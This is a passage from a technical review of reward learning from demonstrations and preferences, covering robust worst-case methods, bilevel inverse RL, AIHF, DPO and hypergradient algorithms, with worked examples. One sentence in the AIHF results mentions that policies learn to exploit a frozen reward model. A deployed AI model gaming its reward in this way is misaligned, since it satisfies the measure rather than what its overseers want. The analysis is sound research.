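Lazzati and Metelli see the same tendency in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid. They reversed the arrow keys, so that pressing left moved the agent right, and planned with the average reward. Under the resulting policies, the agent tried to repeat the expert's key presses. These policies closely resembled one designed to match the expert's occupancy measure as nearly as possible, but weighted all visited states equally. The simulations did not measure the method's loss under a true reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu and colleagues considered $\log \pi(a|s)$ in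 2018, showed that it could lead to errors in new environments, and added assumptions to avoid them.

Replaying the expert's actions can be reasonable if nothing else is known about the reward. However, the average depends heavily on which rewards the learner treats as equally likely, even after correcting the bias between policies. If all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the average over the feasible set is about (−0.27, −0.09, 0.53, −0.13), and the best plan is also to keep trying. If the learner instead knows that moving earns nothing, and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for staying at A and for staying at B, the average becomes (0.3, 0, 0.67, 0), and the best plan is to stay at A. In this example, knowing that people travel for the sake of the destination helps more than weighting all policies fairly.

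### The smallest worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness uses no weights. The feedback again confines the true reward to a set $\mathcal R$. The paper also describes the application by its possible choices $x$ and the loss $L(r,x)$ from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. In planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its shortfall in the environment where it will operate. In other applications, $x$ can be a number or a reward function.

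The robust choice has the smallest worst-case loss:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_x\ \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\ L(r,x), \qquad I = \min_x\ \max_{r \in \mathcal R}\ L(r,x).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call $I$ the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. If $I$ is too large, no choice is safe and the user needs more feedback.

The approach of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no, since the feedback suffices if every remaining reward leads to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with three actions and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0) and $(1-\Delta, 1, 0)$. The best action differs, so the answer is no. But the first action never loses more than $\Delta$, which may be negligible. (They add that playing the first two actions equally often would be better still, but that loses 0.5 under the first reward. The robust mixture plays the second action with probability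 $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, or 9% of the time when $\Delta$ is 0.1.)

On the bad road, suppose again that moving earns nothing and that the other two rewards lie between 0 and 1. Always staying at A loses at most 0.83, under (0, 0, 1, 0), while always trying to reach B can lose 8.17, under (0.9, 0, 1, 0). The robust choice is to stay at A with probability 91% and otherwise keep trying to reach B, with a worst-case loss of 0.75. This plan is close to the best one under the true reward, and the learner finds it without weighing one reward against another.

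The set of possible rewards still matters. If moving can also earn anything between 0 and 1, the feasible set includes both (0, 1, 1, 1), which makes staying at A worthless, and (0.9, 0, 1, 0). No policy can then guarantee a loss below about 4.5, when the highest possible return is 10. The demonstrations are almost useless for planning on the bad road, and we can see this from the measure of uninformativeness before acting on the result.

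### Rob-ReL

Finding the robust policy is hard in general, because it means maximising a convex function over the set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the easier problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another under the true reward. The feedback may include nearly optimal demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories and of whole policies.

The difference between the two policies' returns ranges from $m$ to $M$ over the feasible set. The robust estimate is the midpoint of this range, $(M+m)/2$, and the uninformativeness is half its width, $(M-m)/2$. Finding $m$ and $M$ takes two convex optimisations. Rob-ReL solves each one by alternating between small adjustments to the reward and to the penalties for breaking constraints.

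With high probability, the estimate's error is at most $I + \epsilon$, and the algorithm's estimate of $I$ is itself accurate to within $\epsilon$. For tasks of $H$ steps, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, each policy that has to be estimated requires on the order of

$$\frac{nk H^5}{\epsilon^2 \xi^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

recordings, up to further logarithmic factors. Here $\xi$ is the margin by which at least one reward satisfies every constraint. Rob-ReL also has to explore the environments where the demonstrations took place, so it is not an offline method.

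Because of the margin $\xi$, the theorem does not cover exactly optimal demonstrators with zero tolerance. Nobody can do better than optimal, so a demonstrator's constraint can hold with a margin of $\xi$ only if its tolerance is at least $\xi$. A small tolerance is allowed, but it makes the fraction above very large. With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps, and both $\epsilon$ and $\xi$ equal to 0.1, the fraction is already more than a billion.

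Those are the dimensions of the paper's only experiment, which simulates a three-lane road where a driver called Alice likes passing some objects more than others. Her true rewards are 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true value is 0.39. It received six pieces of feedback and, for simplicity, the exact policies and transition probabilities.

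Over the feasible set, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82 and an actual error of 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers, and a single reward from the set would have hidden this by giving a definite answer.

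### Reporting a reward that cannot be true

Sometimes a user wants a reward function rather than a policy or a number. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the robust choice of reward may lie outside the feasible set, even though choosing from within that set seems an obvious requirement.

Their example has one state, three actions, and two candidate rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). If the learner reports either candidate and the other is correct, the planner chooses an action worth 0 and loses 1. The third action loses only 0.5 whichever candidate is correct. The learner can make the planner choose it by reporting (0, 0, 1), even though that is certainly not the true reward. Adding all the weighted averages of the two candidates to the set doesn't help, because none of them makes the third action strictly better than both others.

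The reward reported in this case is suitable only for producing a cautious plan in the application it was built for. It would mislead anyone who read it as an estimate of what the person wants. When the goal is to estimate the reward itself and the loss is a true distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary pick from the set. For straight-line distance, it always reduces that error by at least 29%.

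In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case choices can be too conservative. The worst-case rule ignores how plausible each reward is, so one far-fetched candidate can determine the plan. On the bad road, staying at A mainly protects against (0.9, 0, 1, 0). Even if everything else known about the demonstrator suggested that staying at A was worth almost nothing to them, the rule would still select it until a constraint removed that candidate. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the result depends on how the user bounds the rewards, which is an arbitrary choice here, as it is for averages.

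More feedback, or a stronger assumption about the feedback already collected, shrinks the feasible set and makes the worst case less severe. Lazzati and Metelli note that a stronger assumption lowers the error that the user can calculate but may increase the error from a false assumption, which the user cannot calculate. In the two-place world, assuming that moving earns nothing reduced the worst-case loss from at least 4.5 to 0.75, but the demonstrations from the good road could not have shown whether that assumption was true.

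## Learning the reward and the policy as one two-level problem

Averaging and worst-case planning both start from a set of rewards. A two-level, or bilevel, method never builds that set. It adjusts a single reward until the best policy for that reward fits the human data, and it returns the reward and the policy together:

$$\max_\theta\ F(\theta,\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\theta).$$

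Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the reward function, such as one value per state-action pair or the weights of a neural network. The outer objective $F$ measures the fit to the data, and the inner objective $J$ is a policy's return under the reward. The optimality constraint applies to the learner's policy, so the demonstrator can make mistakes.

However, the method usually needs a probabilistic model of people, because $F$ is usually the likelihood of the recorded data. An exactly optimal policy would give most mistakes a probability of zero, so one such mistake would rule out the reward that the policy optimizes. The inner objective therefore includes a bonus for randomness, as in the entropy model. Another drawback is that the best fit doesn't reveal a conflict between the sources, whereas an empty intersection does.

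### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, apply this approach to demonstrations alone. Their outer objective is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

$$L_1(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

and the inner objective is the return plus the entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda$. The gradient looks hard to compute, since changing the reward also changes the best policy, but most of the terms cancel.

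Under the entropy model, $\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ equals $(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))/\lambda$, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. When we add up the steps of a trajectory, the value of each next state cancels on average against the value subtracted one step later. Only the rewards and the first value remain:

$$L_1(\theta)=\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[R(\tau;\theta)]-\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)]\Big),$$

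where $R(\tau;\theta)$ is the discounted return. $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the most that any policy can achieve in the inner problem. A small change in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value, so we can treat the policy as fixed when we differentiate. This gives

$$\nabla L_1(\theta)=\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\nabla R(\tau;\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla R(\tau;\theta)]\Big).$$

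The learner raises the reward of what the demonstrator does and lowers the reward of what its own policy does. The two parts balance when the behaviours match. (Other outer objectives generally require a full hypergradient, which includes the policy's response to the reward.)

For the erratic demonstrator in the two-place world, with $\lambda=1$ and a starting reward of zero everywhere, the first policy acts at random. Its shares of time are (0.275, 0.275, 0.225, 0.225), while the demonstrator's are (0.019, 0.171, 0.729, 0.081). The gradient is proportional to the demonstrator's shares minus the policy's, (−0.256, −0.104, 0.504, −0.144). The first update therefore lowers the reward for going to B, even though the demonstrator usually makes that move when it can, because the random policy makes it more often overall. With small enough steps, the reward converges to about (−1.15, 0.06, 1.15,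 −0.06), and the learner's policy then makes the unusual choice 10% of the time, like the demonstrator.

The reward (−3.2, −10, 0, 6.8) differs from the learned reward only by potential shaping, so it produces the same policy. On the bad road, however, the learned reward makes it best to keep trying to reach B, while this one makes it best to stay at A. The learner's updates never move in a shaping direction, so starting from zero, it ends at the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. A different starting point would have produced a different reward from the same data.

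Earlier methods fully solved the inner policy problem before each reward update. Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy improvement with one small reward update, which they estimate from one expert trajectory and one trajectory of the current policy. They prove that this method reaches an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the problem is the dual of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and is concave, so any stationary point is a global optimum. With a neural-network reward, a stationary point may not be a global optimum.

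### Working from a fixed dataset

The learner has to run its own policy to compute the second half of the gradient. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) do this offline by estimating a model of the environment from recorded transitions and running the policy inside it. They subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. In experiments with simulated robots, their method outperformed earlier offline methods, especially with few demonstrations.

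They also prove that their objective is close to the likelihood if the model is accurate on the state-action pairs that the expert visits, so the data need not cover every pair. But under the entropy model, the expert has some chance of taking any action, so the data must still cover every action in every state the expert reaches.

The guarantee also applies only to the likelihood, not to the reward. The learner's policy depends on the reward minus the penalty, so the likelihood depends only on this difference. In the two-place world with the perfect demonstrator, suppose the penalty is 2 on each of the two unseen actions. The reward (1, 0, 0, 1) then gives the same policy as (−1, 0, 0, −1) without a penalty, which makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. But someone who later planned with (1, 0, 0, 1) and no penalty would never leave A. The likelihood alone does not exclude this reward,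 though a learner that starts from zero would not end up with it, because its updates never raise the reward of an action that the demonstrator doesn't take.

### Adding preferences

Li and colleagues extend the outer objective to both kinds of data in a method called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF):

$$L(\theta)=w\,L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta),$$

where $L_2$ is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the comparisons and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. In the inner problem, they replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from an initial policy $\pi_0$:

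$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(\tau;\theta)-\lambda\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ is uniform, the penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus.

In each round of AIHF, the learner first improves its policy for the current reward, using any standard reinforcement learning method. It then samples a demonstration, a trajectory from the new policy, and a labelled pair of clips. It adjusts the reward function slightly to raise the demonstration's reward relative to the trajectory's, and the preferred clip's reward relative to the rejected clip's.

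If $w$ is zero, the policy disappears from the outer objective, so the learner can solve the two levels in sequence, first fitting the reward to the comparisons and then training a policy on it. This is ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, describes the standard pipeline for language models as these two stages after supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on demonstrations. The demonstrations then affect the final policy only through its starting point and the KL penalty.

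Li and colleagues prove that if the size of the reward steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the total number of rounds, then the largest error in the logarithm of the policy's probabilities and the squared length of the gradient, each averaged over the rounds, also shrink at that rate. Halving the bound on either average therefore takes about four times as many rounds. As before, this guarantees only a stationary point, but if the reward is linear in its features, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both concave, so the stationary point is the best solution.

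The theorem does not cover the paper's language-model experiments. It assumes that under any policy, the agent can eventually get from every state to every other. When a language model writes an answer, the state is all the text so far, so the model never returns to an earlier state. The proof also uses exact policy improvements, which a large model can only approximate.

### One prompt and two answers

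Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Demonstrators write the first answer 60% of the time, and judges prefer it 30% of the time. The datasets have equal weight, $\pi_0$ is uniform and $\lambda$ is 1. Let $D$ be the first answer's reward minus the second's. The learner's policy then chooses the first answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-D})$, and a Bradley-Terry judge prefers it with the same probability. Joint training maximises

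$$(0.6+0.3)\log p+(0.4+0.7)\log(1-p),$$

which gives $p=0.9/2=0.45$. At this point the demonstrations push $D$ up with a strength of 0.15 and the preferences push it down with the same strength.

The staged pipeline first clones the demonstrators, so the odds of the first answer are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The reward model then learns $D=\log(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$ from the preferences. Reinforcement learning with the cloned policy as $\pi_0$ multiplies the odds by $e^{D}$, or 0.43, which gives final odds of 0.64 and a probability of about 0.39.

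The disagreement between the two procedures does not show which is better. Averaging makes sense if both sources measure the same preferences with the same amount of noise. Li and colleagues give an example with two equally good answers, where 100 demonstrations split evenly and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. Joint training gives the first answer a probability of 0.51, while the staged pipeline gives it 0.60 because it gives the ten comparisons as much weight as the 100 demonstrations. With 100 of each, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for joint training and about 7 for the staged pipeline.

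That argument assumes the goal is to reproduce how often people choose each answer. Suppose instead that demonstrators and judges both choose the first answer 60% of the time, because it is better but they sometimes make mistakes. Joint training then reproduces their mistakes and chooses the first answer 60% of the time, while the staged pipeline chooses it 69% of the time. A user who wants the better answer would prefer the staged result. If the 60% and 30% in the original example reflect real disagreement about what is good, choosing the first answer with probability 0.45 or 0.39 doesn't resolve that disagreement.

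The result also depends on $\pi_0$. Li and colleagues' larger language-model experiments start from a model that its developers had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. With such a $\pi_0$, joint training in the example gives the first answer 0.50 instead of 0.45, because the demonstrations count twice.

The temperature $\lambda$ makes an even bigger difference. If it falls to 0.1 while the judges' noise stays the same, the staged pipeline gives the first answer a probability of 0.03%, but joint training with a uniform $\pi_0$ gives it 58%. At a low temperature, small differences in reward change the policy a lot, so the demonstrations dominate the joint fit. Li and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 leaves out the factor $1/\lambda$ in the gradient, although their proof includes it. Without this factor, joint training would settle at 41% and favour the other answer. Increasing $w$ can compensate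 for the missing factor, but a value of $w$ is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the gradient it multiplies.

Li and colleagues also argue that joint training makes better use of data when the demonstrations miss some answers. In a simulation with 50 answers, the demonstrations never include the last few. Supervised fine-tuning gives those answers zero probability, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot raise it, whereas joint training recovers them from the comparisons. But the simulation has 200 comparisons for every pair of answers, 245,000 in all, and only 2,000 demonstrations. A real language model also gives almost every answer some probability, so the failure would be less complete.

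### Does the inner problem matter?

For a single choice among fixed answers, the inner problem has the exact solution $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_0e^{R/\lambda}$. Solving for the reward gives $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, up to a constant, so we can train the policy directly without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this for comparisons, and Li and colleagues' Direct AIHF adds the likelihood of the demonstrations. In the example with two answers and a uniform $\pi_0$, Direct AIHF gives the same 0.45 as the full method.

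*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) therefore asks why developers of the most capable models nearly always train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, instead of directly raising the probability of preferred answers. One difference is that dropping the constraint allows policies that are not optimal for any reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example with three answers, in which $\pi_0$ never gives the third and the first is preferred to the second in the only comparison. DPO can put nearly all the probability on the third answer, even though there is no evidence about it, while the constrained policy can never give that answer.

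In practice, reinforcement learning generates new answers and scores them with the reward model, while DPO uses only the answers in the dataset. The same tutorial reports a comparison of the two methods on a dataset of human choices between model answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred reinforcement learning 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with the rest tied. This result supports training on new answers, but the comparison does not test whether the reward should also learn from demonstrations.

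### Robots and language models

Li and colleagues first tested AIHF on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used 10,000 demonstrations from a well-trained policy and 20,000 preferences between data from weaker policies. In the hopping task, the demonstrations had an average return of 3,560, compared with 3,025 for the preferred data and 2,345 for the rejected data. AIHF started from a random policy but outperformed both the staged pipeline and a preference method without a separate reward model, which started from cloned policies. Each result is an average of three runs.

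However, the training data gave AIHF an advantage. The staged pipeline's reward model was trained only on the weaker behaviour, so it had to extrapolate to anything better, while AIHF's reward model was also trained on the expert's behaviour. The comparison included no method that learned a reward from the demonstrations alone, so it does not show whether the preferences helped.

The language-model tests covered two settings. In the first, a one-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 preferences, and a separate reward model scored its answers. In the second, a seven-billion-parameter model learned from 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 preferences, and its score was its average accuracy on six benchmarks. SPIN, in the table, trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers, and IPO is a variant of DPO. Self-play AIHF combines SPIN's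 approach with preferences.

| Method | Data | 1B, 5,000 preferences | 1B, 10,000 preferences | 7B, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.4% |
| DPO | Preferences | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| IPO | Preferences | 0.62 | 0.65 | 62.1% |
| Staged pipeline | Both | 0.71 | 0.90 | – |
| Direct AIHF | Both | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| Self-play AIHF | Both | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.5% |
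| AIHF | Both | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

The best evidence for joint training comes from the small model. AIHF beat the staged pipeline by 0.46 with 5,000 preferences and by 0.29 with 10,000, which fits the idea that demonstrations help most when preferences are scarce. But AIHF's reward model, unlike the staged pipeline's, both learns from demonstrations and keeps learning as the policy changes. The continued learning could matter by itself, since Ibarz and colleagues found that policies learn to exploit a frozen reward model. AIHF can correct some loopholes without new human judgements because it keeps ranking the demonstrations above the policy's latest answers.

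The results for the larger model are weaker evidence about the two-level method. AIHF beat DPO by 1.6 percentage points, but Direct AIHF, which has no inner problem, beat it by 1.1. More than half of AIHF's total gain over DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Li and colleagues' hardware could not run the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at this size, so they generated several answers to each prompt, scored them with the learned reward, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. The table has no staged result for this setting because they didn't run the same procedure with a reward model trained only on preferences.

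They also varied the weight of the demonstrations in Direct AIHF and called the improvement robust. The average score rose from 63.5% to 64.3% as the weight fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, while DPO, which is equivalent to a weight of zero, scored 63.2%. A weight of 0.0001 should have little effect on training, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gain.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, adding demonstrations raised the average score from 71.2% to 72.6%. The reasoning score rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while both chat scores fell slightly. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tutorial explains that the losing answers paired with the demonstrations came from the base model. This test therefore measures the value of the additional data, not of updating the reward and the policy together.

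### Later work on language models

Much of the later work learns rewards from demonstrations alone. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that demonstrations can be more informative than comparisons in personalised or open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a language model this way and report that their method compares well with other demonstration-only methods.

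The 2026 tutorial gives results for this approach on a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned with supervision on the same demonstrations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored out of 10, the model started at 5.37. One round of learning a reward and training on it raised the score to 6.33, and a second raised it to 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The demonstrations therefore still contained useful information that the model had not learned from supervised fine-tuning, at least as measured by this benchmark.

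Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a much simpler reward, built from a few features of each response so that people can interpret it. They train a small classifier on these features to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and use its output as the reward. The reward improved models with and without earlier supervised fine-tuning. They used it for reinforcement learning and to choose among several answers.

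The evidence that adding preferences to demonstrations helps is weaker. The 2026 tutorial presents AIHF as a framework that unifies many methods, but its RewardBench comparison repeats the 2024 numbers. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* found no clear gain from adding preferences in its control tasks. A mixture that also included examples of bad behaviour scored highest in only one of the four tasks, Cliff Walking.

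## How the optimal policy responds to a change in the reward

AIHF avoids calculating how the best policy responds to a change in the reward, but its shortcuts fail when judges compare clips of the learner's own behaviour. The reward then determines the policy, which determines the clips the judges see, so the data change with the reward.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, a paper published at a conference in 2024, made this dependence explicit. Earlier methods train a policy, collect comparisons of its clips, fit a reward to them and repeat. While fitting, they treat the clips as fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this optimises the wrong objective. They instead maximise

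$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau^1,\tau^2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(\tau^1,\tau^2;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the judge's answer and both clips come from the policy that is optimal for the reward $\theta$. The gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward to comparisons. The second sums over the steps of both clips and accounts for the change in which clips appear.

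### The implicit function theorem

The difficult part is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, since the policy depends on the reward only through an optimisation. Let $\phi$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ their best values for the reward $\theta$. At the optimum, the inner objective has zero gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi^*(\theta),\theta)=0.$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so the left side does not change as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating it gives

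$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J+\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J\;\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J.$$

This is the implicit function theorem. The full gradient of the outer objective, or hypergradient, is then

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta F-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi F.$$

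The matrix to invert is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the policy's return. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, calculate that a policy network with 2.6 million parameters has a Hessian with about seven trillion entries. Approximations can avoid storing the full matrix, but they need several extra passes through the network for each reward update.

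PARL's inner problem has no entropy bonus, so a softmax policy always gains by putting more probability on the better action and never reaches a point where the gradient is zero. PARL's formula for the Hessian also wrongly omits the products of first derivatives of the log-probabilities. For a softmax policy that chooses equally often between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives −0.125, but the true second derivative is zero. The paper's convergence theorem assumes exact derivatives, so this error affects the algorithm but not the theorem.

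### One choice between two options

Suppose the learner chooses once between two options, with reward $x$ for the first and 0 for the second. The inner problem has an entropy bonus with $\lambda=1$, and the policy parameter $\phi$ is the log-odds of choosing the first option. If $p$ is the probability of that choice, the gradient of the inner objective is $p(1-p)(x-\phi)$, so the best policy has $\phi=x$. There, the Hessian is $-p(1-p)$ and the mixed derivative is $p(1-p)$. The response of $\phi$ to $x$ is minus the mixed derivative divided by the Hessian, which is 1, so the log-odds rise one for one with the reward. Both derivatives have magnitude about 0.2 at $x=1$, but only about 0.00005 at $x=10$, where a small error in estimating either one could make the estimated ratio very inaccurate.

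Now suppose the policy draws twice from two options, and a Bradley-Terry judge compares the draws. The first option's true reward is 1 higher than the second's. If both draws are the same option, each answer has probability one half under any reward. The table shows the gradient with and without the policy's response to the reward. A positive value means the update raises $x$.

| Reward $x$ | Policy picks first option | Gradient ignoring the response | Response term | Full hypergradient |
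|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.128 | −0.143 | −0.015 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.051 | −0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.018 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

The gradient that omits the policy's response is zero at the true value, $x=1$, while the full hypergradient is zero at about $x=0.8$. A lower $x$ makes the policy more random, so it draws fewer pairs of identical samples, whose preference labels are unpredictable. This improves the average fit even though the reward becomes less accurate.

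The full hypergradient is the correct gradient of PARL's objective, but that objective favours rewards that lead the policy to produce easy comparisons. If one of the candidate rewards is correct and the policy keeps trying both options, collecting fresh comparisons and refitting recovers the correct reward without the response term. PARL's argument for the term is stronger when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the model should be accurate on the behaviour the policy produces. Even then, refitting on fresh clips already shifts the model towards the policy's current behaviour.

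Other outer objectives require the response term. If a designer scores the policy by their own fixed measure, the reward affects the score only through the policy, so a gradient that ignores the response is zero everywhere. PARL's framework also covers this case.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method, PARL, on simulated walking, door-opening and button-pressing tasks, with a simulated teacher who sometimes made human-like errors. Averaged over five runs, it performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE, which follows the usual loop, or PEBBLE combined with the data-augmentation method SURF. After half a million steps, PARL's policy could open the door, while PEBBLE's was stuck. Because these experiments compared whole methods, they do not show how much the response term contributed.

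### Charging for suboptimality

A penalty method avoids the Hessian by letting the policy be suboptimal at a price. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, in effect maximise

$$F(\theta,\pi)-\kappa\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

over the reward and the policy together. The bracket is the suboptimality gap from earlier sections, now applied to the learner's own policy. If $F$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, a weight $\kappa$ of at least $2M/\delta$ keeps the gap at the solution below $\delta$. With a larger gap, switching to the optimal policy would save more in penalties than it could lose in $F$.

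The penalty's gradient with respect to the reward is easy to estimate. It is the difference between the average discounted reward gradients under the optimal policy and under the current policy. It requires no second derivatives, but the learner has to train both policies. Shen and colleagues also propose a penalty that uses optimal Q-values to compare actions in each state. Its weight needs to grow only as $1/\sqrt\delta$, but the penalty measures suboptimality differently.

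In the two-option example at $x=1$ with $\kappa=10$, the best policy for the reward picks the first option 73.1% of the time. The policy that maximises the penalised objective picks it 0.2 percentage points less often. Multiplying this change by $\kappa$ gives −0.0200, close to the exact response term of −0.0202.

The approximation is sensitive to noise. If the learner sampled the two policies independently, it would need about ten million choices from each to measure such a small difference to within 10%. A larger $\kappa$ makes the approximation more accurate but amplifies the noise.

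Shen and colleagues tested their method on three Atari games, using preferences generated from the true score. It scored higher than the standard loop on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. On Seaquest it reached about the same final score but trained more steadily.

### Using the form of the optimal policy

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda$, as before. Differentiating this gives the term that PARL needed the Hessian for:

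$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=\frac{\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)-\nabla_\theta V(s)}{\lambda}.$$

Yang, Gao and Yuan used this idea in 2025 for problems with finitely many states and actions. Saxena and colleagues extended it to policy networks in July 2026. They replace the two gradients on the right with functions $W$ and $U$ that satisfy

$$W(s,a)=\nabla_\theta r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')],\qquad U(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,W(s,a).$$

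These are the equations for a Q-function and a value function, with the reward replaced by its gradient. The change in the policy drops out, as it did for the likelihood of demonstrations. A learner can therefore estimate $W$ and $U$ with standard methods for learning values. In the two-option example, $W$ is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, and $U$ is $p$. The formula gives $1-p$ for the first option, which is the derivative of $\log p$.

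$W$ and $U$ equal the true gradients only if the policy network can represent the optimal policy exactly. If it can't, the exact gradient includes a term for the mismatch that has no convenient recursive formula. Saxena and colleagues therefore call $W$ and $U$ surrogates, and their error bound includes a term that more data cannot remove. $W$ and $U$ each have one output per reward parameter, or about 130,000 outputs for each reward network in their experiments.

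Those experiments used two simulated tasks, walker-walk and cheetah-run, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk and a cheetah-like one learns to run. In each training run, a scripted teacher answered 500 queries by picking whichever of two 50-step clips had the higher true return. Saxena and colleagues compared their method with the penalty method from *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Over 500,000 steps and five random seeds, the new method earned higher total reward on both tasks. The results are shown as learning curves, without a table of final scores. Saxena and colleagues did not compare their method with PARL, whose Hessian would not fit in the computer's memory.

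Saxena and colleagues take the result as support for their theory, but higher curves at a single budget don't show how the data needed grows with the accuracy required. They also set the temperature to 100, which divides the response term in their formula by 100. Without a run that omits this term, we can't tell whether it helped.

### How much data the methods need

The theoretical results count the samples needed to bring the average squared length of the outer gradient down to $\varepsilon$. Many of them rely on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition,

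$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\phi J\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(\max J-J\big)\quad\text{for some fixed }\mu>0,$$

which implies that a policy with zero gradient is optimal. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main assumptions about the inner problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | PL, a single optimum, exact derivatives | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates; no sample count |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions, regularisation | $\kappa\,\varepsilon^{-1}$ iterations; no sample count |
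| Gaur, Singh and colleagues | PL | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples |
| Saxena and colleagues | PL, a locally isolated optimum, a nearly sufficient policy network | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples |

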